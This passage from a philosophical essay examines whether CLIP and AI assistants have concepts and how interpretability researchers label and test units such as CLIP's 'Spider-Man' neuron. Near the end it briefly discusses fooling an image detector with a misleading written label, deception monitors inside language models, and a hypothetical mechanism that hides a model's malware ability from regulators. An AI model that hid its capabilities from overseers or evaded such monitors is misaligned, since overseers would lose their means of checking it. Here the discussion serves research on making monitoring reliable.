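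The patient doesn't know what settles whether he has arthritis, so being able to explain this can't be necessary for having the concept. He also rejects an inference that any doctor would insist on, from arthritis to a problem in a joint, which counts against requirements about inference. Putnam's case casts doubt on requiring people to weigh cues, because he can't identify an elm by its bark or leaves, whether or not the tree carries a misleading label. If he nevertheless has the concept, then people who speak a language can have concepts of things they can't recognise, and responding alike to photographs and names can't be necessary for having a concept either.

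A defender of explanation could reply that Putnam knows a botanist's judgment would settle the question. But the same is true for beeches and every other tree, so this knowledge can't be what makes his concept a concept of elms. The reply also assumes that somebody has the knowledge Putnam lacks, yet people thought about gold for thousands of years before anyone could say what makes a metal gold.

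A weaker condition still holds. To have a concept, one must treat one's own verdicts as open to correction, as Burge's patient does when he gives up his claim after the doctor corrects him. If he had answered, "I call this arthritis, and I don't care what doctors call it," we would have reason to think he was using the word for something else. This condition requires much less than Davidson's idea of objective truth, because the patient need not think about beliefs at all. It is also easier to meet than Allen's test in one respect, since someone else may point out the mistake.

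Relying on others still requires a limited form of cue weighing, however, because it takes some ability to tell a statement about a thing from writing that merely happens to be on or near it. A botanist who says "that's an elm" and someone who carves "elm" into a bench under a beech both produce a word near a tree, but Putnam should believe the botanist and ignore the carving. A person who accepted every nearby word as a verdict would call the labelled apple an iPod, and would not be relying on experts.

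### Can a machine rely on others in this way?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) that a chatbot could acquire our concepts as Burge's patient acquired his. He imagines a medical chatbot that receives only text. It has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and it uses the word for a mark that a patient made with a marker pen. The patient corrects it, and if the chatbot changes its use of the word accordingly, it defers to her.

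Besides deference, Butlin relies on an idea shared by Fodor and Millikan, that we can keep track of things through what other people tell us. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call can still know when there are curlews about if a friend always mentions hearing one. A chatbot could likewise keep track of headaches through people who say they have one. It would never have had a headache, but Butlin regards this as one more form of incomplete understanding. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, became an author, and he thinks it far from clear that people who can't see fail to understand the word "red".

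Butlin does not extend this to language models such as GPT-3, which learned only to continue texts. In his view, what a system represents depends on the tasks that shaped it. Asked who was king of England before John, GPT-3 might give the right answer because it represents that John succeeded Richard I, or only because it represents that sentences to this effect are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because such a model can be expected to repeat common misconceptions. Later uses of GPT-3 for other purposes do not change his verdict, since they did not shape the model.

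This part of the argument is less convincing. Telling the two explanations apart is as hard as telling whether CLIP represents objects or likely captions, and a network might predict sentences about kings well because it represents who succeeded whom. Present-day assistants are also harder to classify than GPT-3. Companies first train them to continue texts and then reward them for answers that people find helpful or that turn out to be correct, and many assistants accept pictures. By Butlin's standard, rewards for describing pictures correctly would give an assistant a task that concerns the things in the pictures. Outsiders can rarely check how much of the training used such rewards.

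CLIP learned which words tend to accompany which pictures, from captions whose writers were not always saying what an object was. Someone who posts a picture of the labelled apple may write "iPod" because the label is the joke. We might say that CLIP defers to its caption writers, but this differs from Putnam's reliance on people who are trying to classify trees.

### A single unit, CLIP and an assistant

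The table shows how each condition applies to a single unit, the whole of CLIP, and an assistant that can describe the picture as "an apple with a label reading iPod".

| Condition | Single unit | CLIP | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing cues | Responds to the labelled apple or not, but gives no verdict | Succeeds in about half of conflict trials | Succeeds here; needs testing on new items |
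| Correcting its own errors | Does not apply | No | Possible within a conversation |
| Explaining why a cue settles the matter | Does not apply | No | Can state a reason |
| Drawing inferences | Does not apply | Only scores how well pictures and sentences match | Can state them |
| Recombining concepts | Does not apply | Testable with swapped descriptions | Testable with new combinations |
| Use without a stimulus | Can take part, as concept cells do in recall | No | Can bring up things nobody has mentioned |
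| Accepting correction | Does not apply | No | Possible; needs testing |

Most of the first column is empty because a unit can neither meet nor fail these conditions. A wrong letter can make a word misspelt, but the letter itself isn't misspelt. Similarly, the spider neuron may be part of the reason CLIP gives a wrong answer, but the neuron itself doesn't give answers. It also has no other concepts to combine with its own, and it can't take anything back.

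Even what a unit represents depends on the system around it. Camp (2021) makes this point about vervet monkeys, whose alarm calls differ by predator. Each call links a type of predator to a type of escape, and it represents what it does only because it belongs to this arrangement. Camp adds that the arrangement is simple, since each type of call works independently of the others.

CLIP as a whole can be right or wrong about which description fits a picture. It can't correct itself, because it processes each picture once and its weights no longer change after training. Its weights did change in response to errors during training, but the training program identified the errors. A child also learns from other people's corrections, but she can take "no, that's a beetle" as a reason against what she has just said, whereas a network's weights change without the network registering an error.

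Inference is a problem for CLIP because it compares "apple" and "fruit" by the cosine between their arrows, which is the same in both directions. A single cosine therefore can't express that every apple is a fruit but not every fruit is an apple. The difference might still show up across many pictures, if photographs of apples matched "a fruit" well while photographs of bananas matched "a fruit" but not "an apple". CLIP's scores would then agree with the inference, although CLIP has no step that goes from one sentence to another.

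The assistant's description is better evidence than CLIP's score, because it says which is the fruit and which is the writing. But the labelled apple became well known in 2021, and descriptions of it may have been in the assistant's training data. A fair test would use unfamiliar pairs in both arrangements, such as a stapler labelled "lemon" and a lemon labelled "stapler". Most of the vision-language models in one comparison were better at reading the word than at naming the object, so success on one famous picture is weak evidence.

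To test whether an assistant treats its verdicts as open to correction, we could challenge all of them, right or wrong. Suppose it identifies 80 of 100 pictured objects correctly. For each of the 80, someone insists on a wrong answer without evidence. For each of the other 20, someone gives the right answer and supplies a clearer photograph. An assistant that never changes its mind ends with 80 right answers, and one that always gives in ends with 20. One that keeps 76 of its 80 right answers and corrects 15 of its 20 wrong ones ends with 91. Neither of the first two treats a verdict as something that evidence can overturn, although always giving in can look like modesty in a single conversation.

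An explanation is harder to assess. If someone asks the assistant why the label doesn't matter, it may reply that a sticker doesn't change what a fruit is, but it could have picked up that sentence from a text. Follow-up questions would help, especially about cases where the usual answer is wrong, such as an apple-shaped kitchen timer. Davidson thought that, given enough time and the right surroundings, we can tell whether something thinks without a clear idea of what is inside it. If he was right, an interpretability study of one unit won't settle the matter, although it might explain why the assistant does well or badly.

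### Is the requirement meant to keep machines out?

The history doesn't support the suspicion that philosophers add a new requirement whenever a machine meets the old ones. Davidson aimed his argument mainly at animals, and he gave at least ten talks entitled "Why animals can't think". He had no doubt that someone could in principle build a thinking machine, though he was certain that nobody had yet done so. Allen wrote his conditions for animals. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a preprint about current AI systems, notes that researchers have asked the same questions about animals and infants.

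Even an old requirement can be unfair if we apply it only to machines. We can check by applying it to children and animals too, and the requirement of explanation does badly. Keil's five-year-olds tended to say that the altered raccoon had become a skunk, so they didn't know what settles whether something is a raccoon. If explanation were necessary, they would lack the concept of a raccoon, and so would many adults in Asplin's version of the study. Davidson is consistent, since he would accept a conclusion of this kind for animals and for infants who can't yet speak. But anyone who thinks that a five-year-old knows what a raccoon is has a reason to drop the requirement, for machines as well as for children.

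Openness to correction is a better condition. A child who calls a beetle a spider and accepts that it isn't one meets it, and so does Burge's patient. Some animals may meet it too, if the experiments on self-monitoring hold up. The condition doesn't rule out machines. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, already say that image-recognition systems appear to have some understanding of objects and scenes.

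The condition can be the same for everyone even though the evidence differs. A two-year-old who holds up a drawing of a whisk and says it is a picture of a whisk hasn't read millions of sentences explaining the difference between pictures and things. An assistant has, so the same words from an assistant are weaker evidence. It is fair to ask an assistant for more evidence than we ask of a child, such as success with new objects and with corrections that nobody could have written down in advance. A monkey can't tell us anything, so researchers have to look for signs of self-correction in what it does, and simple learning can often produce the same signs.

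## What label may an interpretability researcher give such a unit?

A single unit can neither possess a concept nor correct itself, but a researcher who studies one still has to name it. Other people will rely on that name without seeing the hundreds of pictures it is based on. OpenAI called CLIP's neuron 244 a "Spider-Man" neuron. "Spider neuron" would fit about as well, but the choice of name changes which of the neuron's responses count as mistakes.

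### How units get their names

Most names come from looking at the pictures that excite a unit most. Researchers can search a collection for these pictures or compute one. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan proposed starting from an arbitrary input and adjusting it until the neuron's activity is as high as possible, according to Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024). Goh and colleagues used both methods on CLIP and labeled each neuron after looking at hundreds of items that excited it.

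Nobody can label millions of units by hand. *Network Dissection* (2017) was perhaps the first method to automate the labelling, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025). It uses pictures in which every region already has a label, such as "snow" or "tree". It finds the regions where a neuron is most active and picks the label whose regions overlap them best, so a neuron can only get a label already used in the pictures. Later versions allowed combinations such as "cat OR dog", or weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat".

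MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) replaced the fixed list of labels with a generated free-form description of the picture regions that excite a neuron. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) needs no labelled pictures. It uses CLIP to score how well each word on a long list fits each picture, then gives the neuron the word whose scores best match the neuron's activity across the pictures.

Using CLIP as the judge is awkward in the case of the apple labelled "iPod". If CLIP scores the apple as an iPod and the neuron also responds to it, "iPod" looks like an excellent label for the neuron, and the error goes unnoticed because CLIP makes it too.

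In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to score explanations of neurons in language models. One model reads passages marked with a neuron's activity and writes an explanation. A model given only this explanation then predicts the neuron's activity on each piece of text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. Newer methods let a language model revise its own guesses, as *LINE* (2026) does for vision neurons.

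### How good are the names?

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored explanations for 800 visual neurons, 800 text neurons and 800 neurons that respond to both images and text. It generated each explanation from five of the neuron's 20 most exciting items and tested it on five others from the same 20. The explanations scored 0.160, 0.240 and 0.235 respectively. Explanations generated from five random items scored 0.140, 0.149 and 0.175, so using the most exciting items helped only a little. Because all the test items came from the top 20, the scores can't show whether a neuron responds to something else at lower levels.

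*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines the methods for scoring neuron explanations. Its opening example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only for the first three, and the right label is "pet".

| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
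|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Only this measure ranks "pet" first. Researchers use the first measure when they show people a neuron's strongest examples and ask whether the label fits, but it doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

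Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron. Starting from a correct label, they removed it from half of the items it fitted in one test, and in the other they doubled the number of labelled items by adding the label to others at random. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five measures did, including overlap and correlation. The measure that used only the neuron's strongest examples never gave a lower score when they added wrong items. Correlation passed when the test items were a random sample, but when half of them were the neuron's strongest examples, as in OpenAI's 2023 method, its score fell for only 60% of real neurons in the test with added items.

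They also compared the measures on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a network's last layer. A value of 1 means every correct label scored higher than every incorrect one, and guessing gives about 0. Correlation reached 0.88, and judging the strongest examples reached 0.67.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues analysed their brain recordings with the area under the curve, treating the person's presence in a picture as the truth and the cell's firing as the score. A measure of this kind failed the test with removed items because it favours labels that are too specific. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient sees 87 pictures, seven of Jennifer Aniston and three of Lisa Kudrow, and that a cell fires equally to all ten and to nothing else. The label "Aniston" gets an area of 0.98, because only three of the 80 other pictures show Kudrow. The overlap between the pictures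 of Aniston and the pictures that make the cell fire is only 0.7.

Even a good measure needs the right test items. Suppose a collection of 10,000 pictures includes 100 spiders and two apples labelled "spider", and a unit is active for only these 102 pictures. The label "spider" then has an overlap of 100/102, or 0.98. If there were 100 labelled apples and the unit were active for all of them, the overlap would drop to 0.5. Ordinary collections contain few pictures in which a written word conflicts with the object shown, so a score on them gives almost no evidence of how the unit responds to such conflicts.

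The choice of collection can mislead researchers more generally. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's strongest examples in one set of sentences seemed to share a single simple idea, but the pattern did not hold in other sets. They concluded that some patterns belong to a dataset rather than to the model as a whole, and advised researchers to use several datasets. For the spider neuron, wildlife photographs might suggest the label "spider", a collection of comics "Spider-Man", and pictures of signs "words like 'spider'".

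Some units may be less at risk than others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word should behave more consistently, and it draws its examples from at least two different kinds of text. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activity in only one of those kinds.

### Definitions that a label-following unit can meet

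*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. It defines a feature associated with a concept as a structure in the network's activity that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression" of the concept.

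This is stricter than the original test, since a unit that responds alike to photographs, drawings and written words may still have no effect on the output. Their example is a neuron that is active when the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If changing its activity also moves the output towards or away from blue-related ideas, they conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue.

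Now take a unit that responds to photographs of iPods, drawings of iPods and the word "iPod", including the word on an apple.

"iPod" counts as a concept because we can recognise the same information about iPods in photographs, drawings and written words. The unit's activity predicts iPods, because the word and the device tend to appear together in ordinary pictures. If raising its activity also makes the network answer "iPod" more often, and lowering it makes the network give that answer less often, then the unit is a feature for the concept of an iPod. The apple labelled "iPod" doesn't change this, because a predictor may have exceptions, and the unit still pushes the answer towards "iPod" in that case.

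Barez and colleagues would probably accept this. They say that being identifiable across contexts concerns what the information means, not how anyone recognises it. Someone may need the rest of a sentence to tell whether "bank" means a financial institution, but the concept they identify is the same in each context. Their definition of a concept therefore doesn't cover how a system decides which cue to rely on. That is reasonable for a survey of many kinds of model, but it makes the definition of little use for choosing a label.

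The unit could instead have a different concept, something like "an iPod, shown or named", and track it without error. The definitions allow both labels and give no reason to prefer either, which is the disjunction problem again. They also don't settle whether the unit is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several distinct concepts, because that depends on whether the device and its name are one concept or two.

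### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction in the network's activity, and the content is what it represents. The vehicle of a no-entry sign is a painted piece of metal, and its content is that drivers may not enter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" for both.

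A researcher who labels neuron 244 "spider" is making a claim about its content, meaning what it represents. The neuron itself is the vehicle that carries this content, and a researcher can measure its responses and effects exactly and still be wrong about what it represents. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a vehicle, which they connect to a concept through prediction and causal influence. Williams and colleagues go further and ask what makes a representation one of cats rather than of dogs or "cat-shaped things". For the spider unit, we also need to consider whether it represents "things called spiders".

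In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned philosophical criteria for what a representation represents into advice for experiments. She argued that one popular method, iterative null space projection, can't separate the property a researcher has in mind from another that tends to occur with it. The method trains a classifier to read a property from the network's activity, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this until no classifier of that type can find the property. If pictures of spiders often contain the word "spider", removing the information that a spider is present could easily remove information about the word too. A drop in the network's performance then wouldn't show which of the two it had been using.

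Research on whether language models have beliefs had a similar problem. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell from a model's activity whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing classifiers of this type generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. The experiments needed to justify the term came later, when Marks and Tegmark built new datasets and changed the relevant activity to see what happened.

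### Labels that grow with the evidence

Researchers would do better to extend the label as they get experimental results. Five kinds of experiment matter for a unit that responds to both pictures and words.

| Experiment | What researchers do | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated trials | Show each rendering alone | The unit responds to only one kind of picture |
| Look-alikes | Show similar spellings, similar shapes and associated things | It responds to letters, an outline or a wider topic |
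| Conflict trials | Put a thing and a wrong name in one picture, both ways round | It follows the word regardless of the thing, or the thing regardless of the word |
| Intervention | Raise and lower the unit's activity | The network makes no use of it |
| Later layers | Trace which answers the unit supports | The network uses it for something other than the label suggests |

**Isolated trials** should cover weak responses as well as strong ones. For a few CLIP neurons, Goh and colleagues divided the range of activity into equal bands and collected the same number of pictures for each, checking millions of pictures to fill the outermost bands. A person then sorted the pictures without seeing how active the neuron had been. This showed what share of the pictures at each level belonged to the supposed subject. The researchers warn that it doesn't show how many pictures of the subject barely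 affect the neuron, because those are hard to find among the huge number of other pictures that also barely affect it. Measuring that takes a second collection chosen by subject, which for a spider unit might be a few hundred pictures of spiders of many species.

Look-alikes for "spider" would include the words "spied", "cider" and "glider", along with crabs, cracked glass and chandeliers. Cobwebs and Batman would test whether the unit also responds to things associated with spiders. These tests would catch cases like CLIP's neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip.

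**Conflict trials** need both an apple labelled "spider" and a spider labelled "apple". As with the three invented spider detectors, the labelled apple alone can't show whether the unit always follows the word over the picture. A program can add wrong words to thousands of photographs, so this step takes little more work than the first step.

Intervening on a unit shows whether the network uses it. Feucht and Bau describe how switching off a single snow unit in a network that classifies scenes lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels. Raising the activity of door units added doors only in sensible places, never in the sky, so a unit's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because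 other units may supply the same information.

How later layers use a unit's activity can explain an apparent failure in conflict trials. Suppose a unit is active for the apple labelled "spider", but later layers use it only to answer questions about the picture's topic and use other units to decide whether a spider is present. The unit's response to the apple is then not an error, and "spider present" is the wrong label.

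In CLIP, researchers can check this with a short calculation. Goh and colleagues approximate the match between a picture and a caption as

score ≈ (x · Wt) / (|x| |t|)

where x lists the activity of the neurons near the end of the image encoder, t is the caption's list of numbers, W is a table of weights, and |x| and |t| are the lengths of x and t. Wt has one number for each neuron. The number for neuron 244 shows how strongly that neuron supports the caption. We could calculate it for "a photo of a spider", "a sign with the word spider on it" and "a drawing of Spider-Man". If the numbers for the first two are nearly equal, this neuron does nothing to help CLIP tell a spider from its name, though others might.

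Goh and colleagues used this method on words for emotions and found, for example, that "bored" draws on a neuron for "relaxed" and one for "grumpy". The method ignores how CLIP combines different parts of a picture, so they checked the leading neuron for each emotion by raising its activity.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a reason for going this far. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The explanation "it recognises the spider's shape" could predict every answer on a set of wildlife photographs even if the network was reading the captions printed underneath.

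### Relabelling neuron 244

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the "Spider-Man" neuron by looking through the pictures that most excite CLIP's neurons, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The article goes further with some other neurons than with this one.

| Experiment | Results in the 2021 article | Status for neuron 244 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated trials | Responds to photographs and drawings of spiders and Spider-Man, and to the word "spider" | Done with examples, but not across the whole range of activity |
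| Look-alikes | The word "spider" and some others excite it | Partly done for words; not reported for shapes |
| Conflict trials | Misleading words changed the answers of the whole model | Not reported |
| Intervention | Raised the activity of emotion neurons on a blank image | Not reported |
| Later layers | Traced the neurons that support emotion words | Not reported |

On this evidence, a fair label would be "neuron 244: responds to spiders and Spider-Man in photographs and drawings, and to the printed word 'spider'; response when picture and word conflict not reported". If the neuron also responded to an apple labelled "spider", the label could become "spiders and Spider-Man, shown or named". If it did not respond to that apple but did respond to a spider labelled "apple", a researcher could argue for "spiders and Spider-Man", with a note that the neuron also responds to the word on its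 own.

The label "Spider-Man" alone would need different evidence, showing either that ordinary spiders excite the neuron only weakly or that later layers use it mainly for the superhero.

Millions of labels this long would be impractical to search or remember. A short name is fine for finding a unit again, provided a note beside it shows how far the testing went. "Spider (isolated trials only)" is barely longer than "spider", and from it a reader can see that an alarm shouldn't rely on the unit.

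### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a website uses a unit labelled "gun" to flag photographs of handguns. Of 100,000 uploaded pictures, 100 show a gun and another 900 show only the word, on film posters, shop signs and T-shirts. A unit that responds to both raises 1,000 alarms, 90% of them false. Developers who had tested it only on photographs without writing would have expected almost no false alarms. Missing a real gun is more dangerous. If the unit does not respond to the object whenever the picture also contains writing, a seller can avoid detection by placing a note reading "umbrella" beside the gun.

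A similar problem arises with monitors inside language models. Barez and colleagues note that when a classifier flags deceptive reasoning in a model, researchers still need targeted interventions to find out whether the flag is a false alarm. A unit labelled "deception" might respond to deception as a topic, and so raise a false alarm when the model summarises a novel about a con man.

A label can also be too broad to act on. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that withhold information. One hides from regulators that a model can write malware, another suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and the third holds back a diagnosis from someone with sharp chest pain and tells them to get emergency care. If all three were labelled "deception", someone who removed everything with that label would lose two mechanisms worth keeping.

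### Do networks and people share concepts?

Some researchers draw a much larger conclusion from units of this kind. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with John Wentworth, the world is structured so that very different learners will arrive at many of the same concepts. The *Platonic representation hypothesis* predicts that networks will come to represent the world in similar ways even when their training differs. Barez and colleagues discuss it among four core hypotheses of their field. No one has rigorously proven any of the four.

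Multimodal neurons look like good evidence for such views. A brain and CLIP have little in common, yet both contain units that respond to someone's photograph, drawing and name. When OpenAI announced *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, it said CLIP's concepts span "a large subset of the human visual lexicon". Goh and colleagues also noticed that CLIP's neurons form a rough hierarchy like that of ImageNet's categories, although CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. They suggested this might be "a universal feature of learning systems".

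The weak point of the argument is that people wrote CLIP's captions and ImageNet's hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database of English words. The resemblance may therefore come from a shared language and tell us little about the world. Sheridan Feucht makes a related point in the notes by Feucht and Bau. CLIP has to connect pictures with high-level meanings to succeed at its task, so Feucht finds it a little odd to compare the result with Halle Berry cells. Feucht adds that those cells are contentious, and that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the 2005 researchers, now doubts that line of work.

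Supporters of convergence can answer with the system that Schwettmann and colleagues studied, which contained multimodal neurons although its vision and language parts were trained separately. If one connecting layer is enough to join the two parts, they may already have organised the world in compatible ways. This is a better argument than the one from CLIP, but the language part and the connecting layer were still trained on human writing. The result shows only that a network can translate between the two parts, which is possible even if their concepts have different boundaries.

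The neurons also vary from one network to the next. Goh and colleagues found a neuron for Australia in every version of CLIP they examined, but not always one for the United Kingdom, which sometimes seemed to be part of a neuron for Europe. Supporters can fairly reply that a model without a neuron for the United Kingdom may represent it with a combination of neurons. In philosophers' terms, the vehicles differ but the content may be the same. By the same reasoning, finding a neuron for the same thing in two systems is not very strong evidence that the content agrees, and a list of the pictures that excite the neurons doesn't settle whether it does.

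Labels can even make artificial neurons appear to agree with brain cells. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a method that uses vision-language models to write descriptions of neurons in the visual system of monkeys. The researchers test these descriptions in further experiments, whereas many labels for artificial neurons get less testing. But if similar models label both brain cells and artificial neurons, the two sets of labels will use the same vocabulary whether or not the units do the same job. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may have concepts for which people have no word. An automatic labeller would presumably give a unit for such a concept the nearest English phrase, making the unit look more human than it is.

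The mixed set of labelled apples and salt jars proposed earlier for comparing people with models would be a better test. If people and models sorted these alike, and changed their answers alike when the setting changed, it would be reasonable to say that they share a concept of a spider. From the responses to photographs, drawings and names alone, a researcher can say that both have learned which pictures go with which words.
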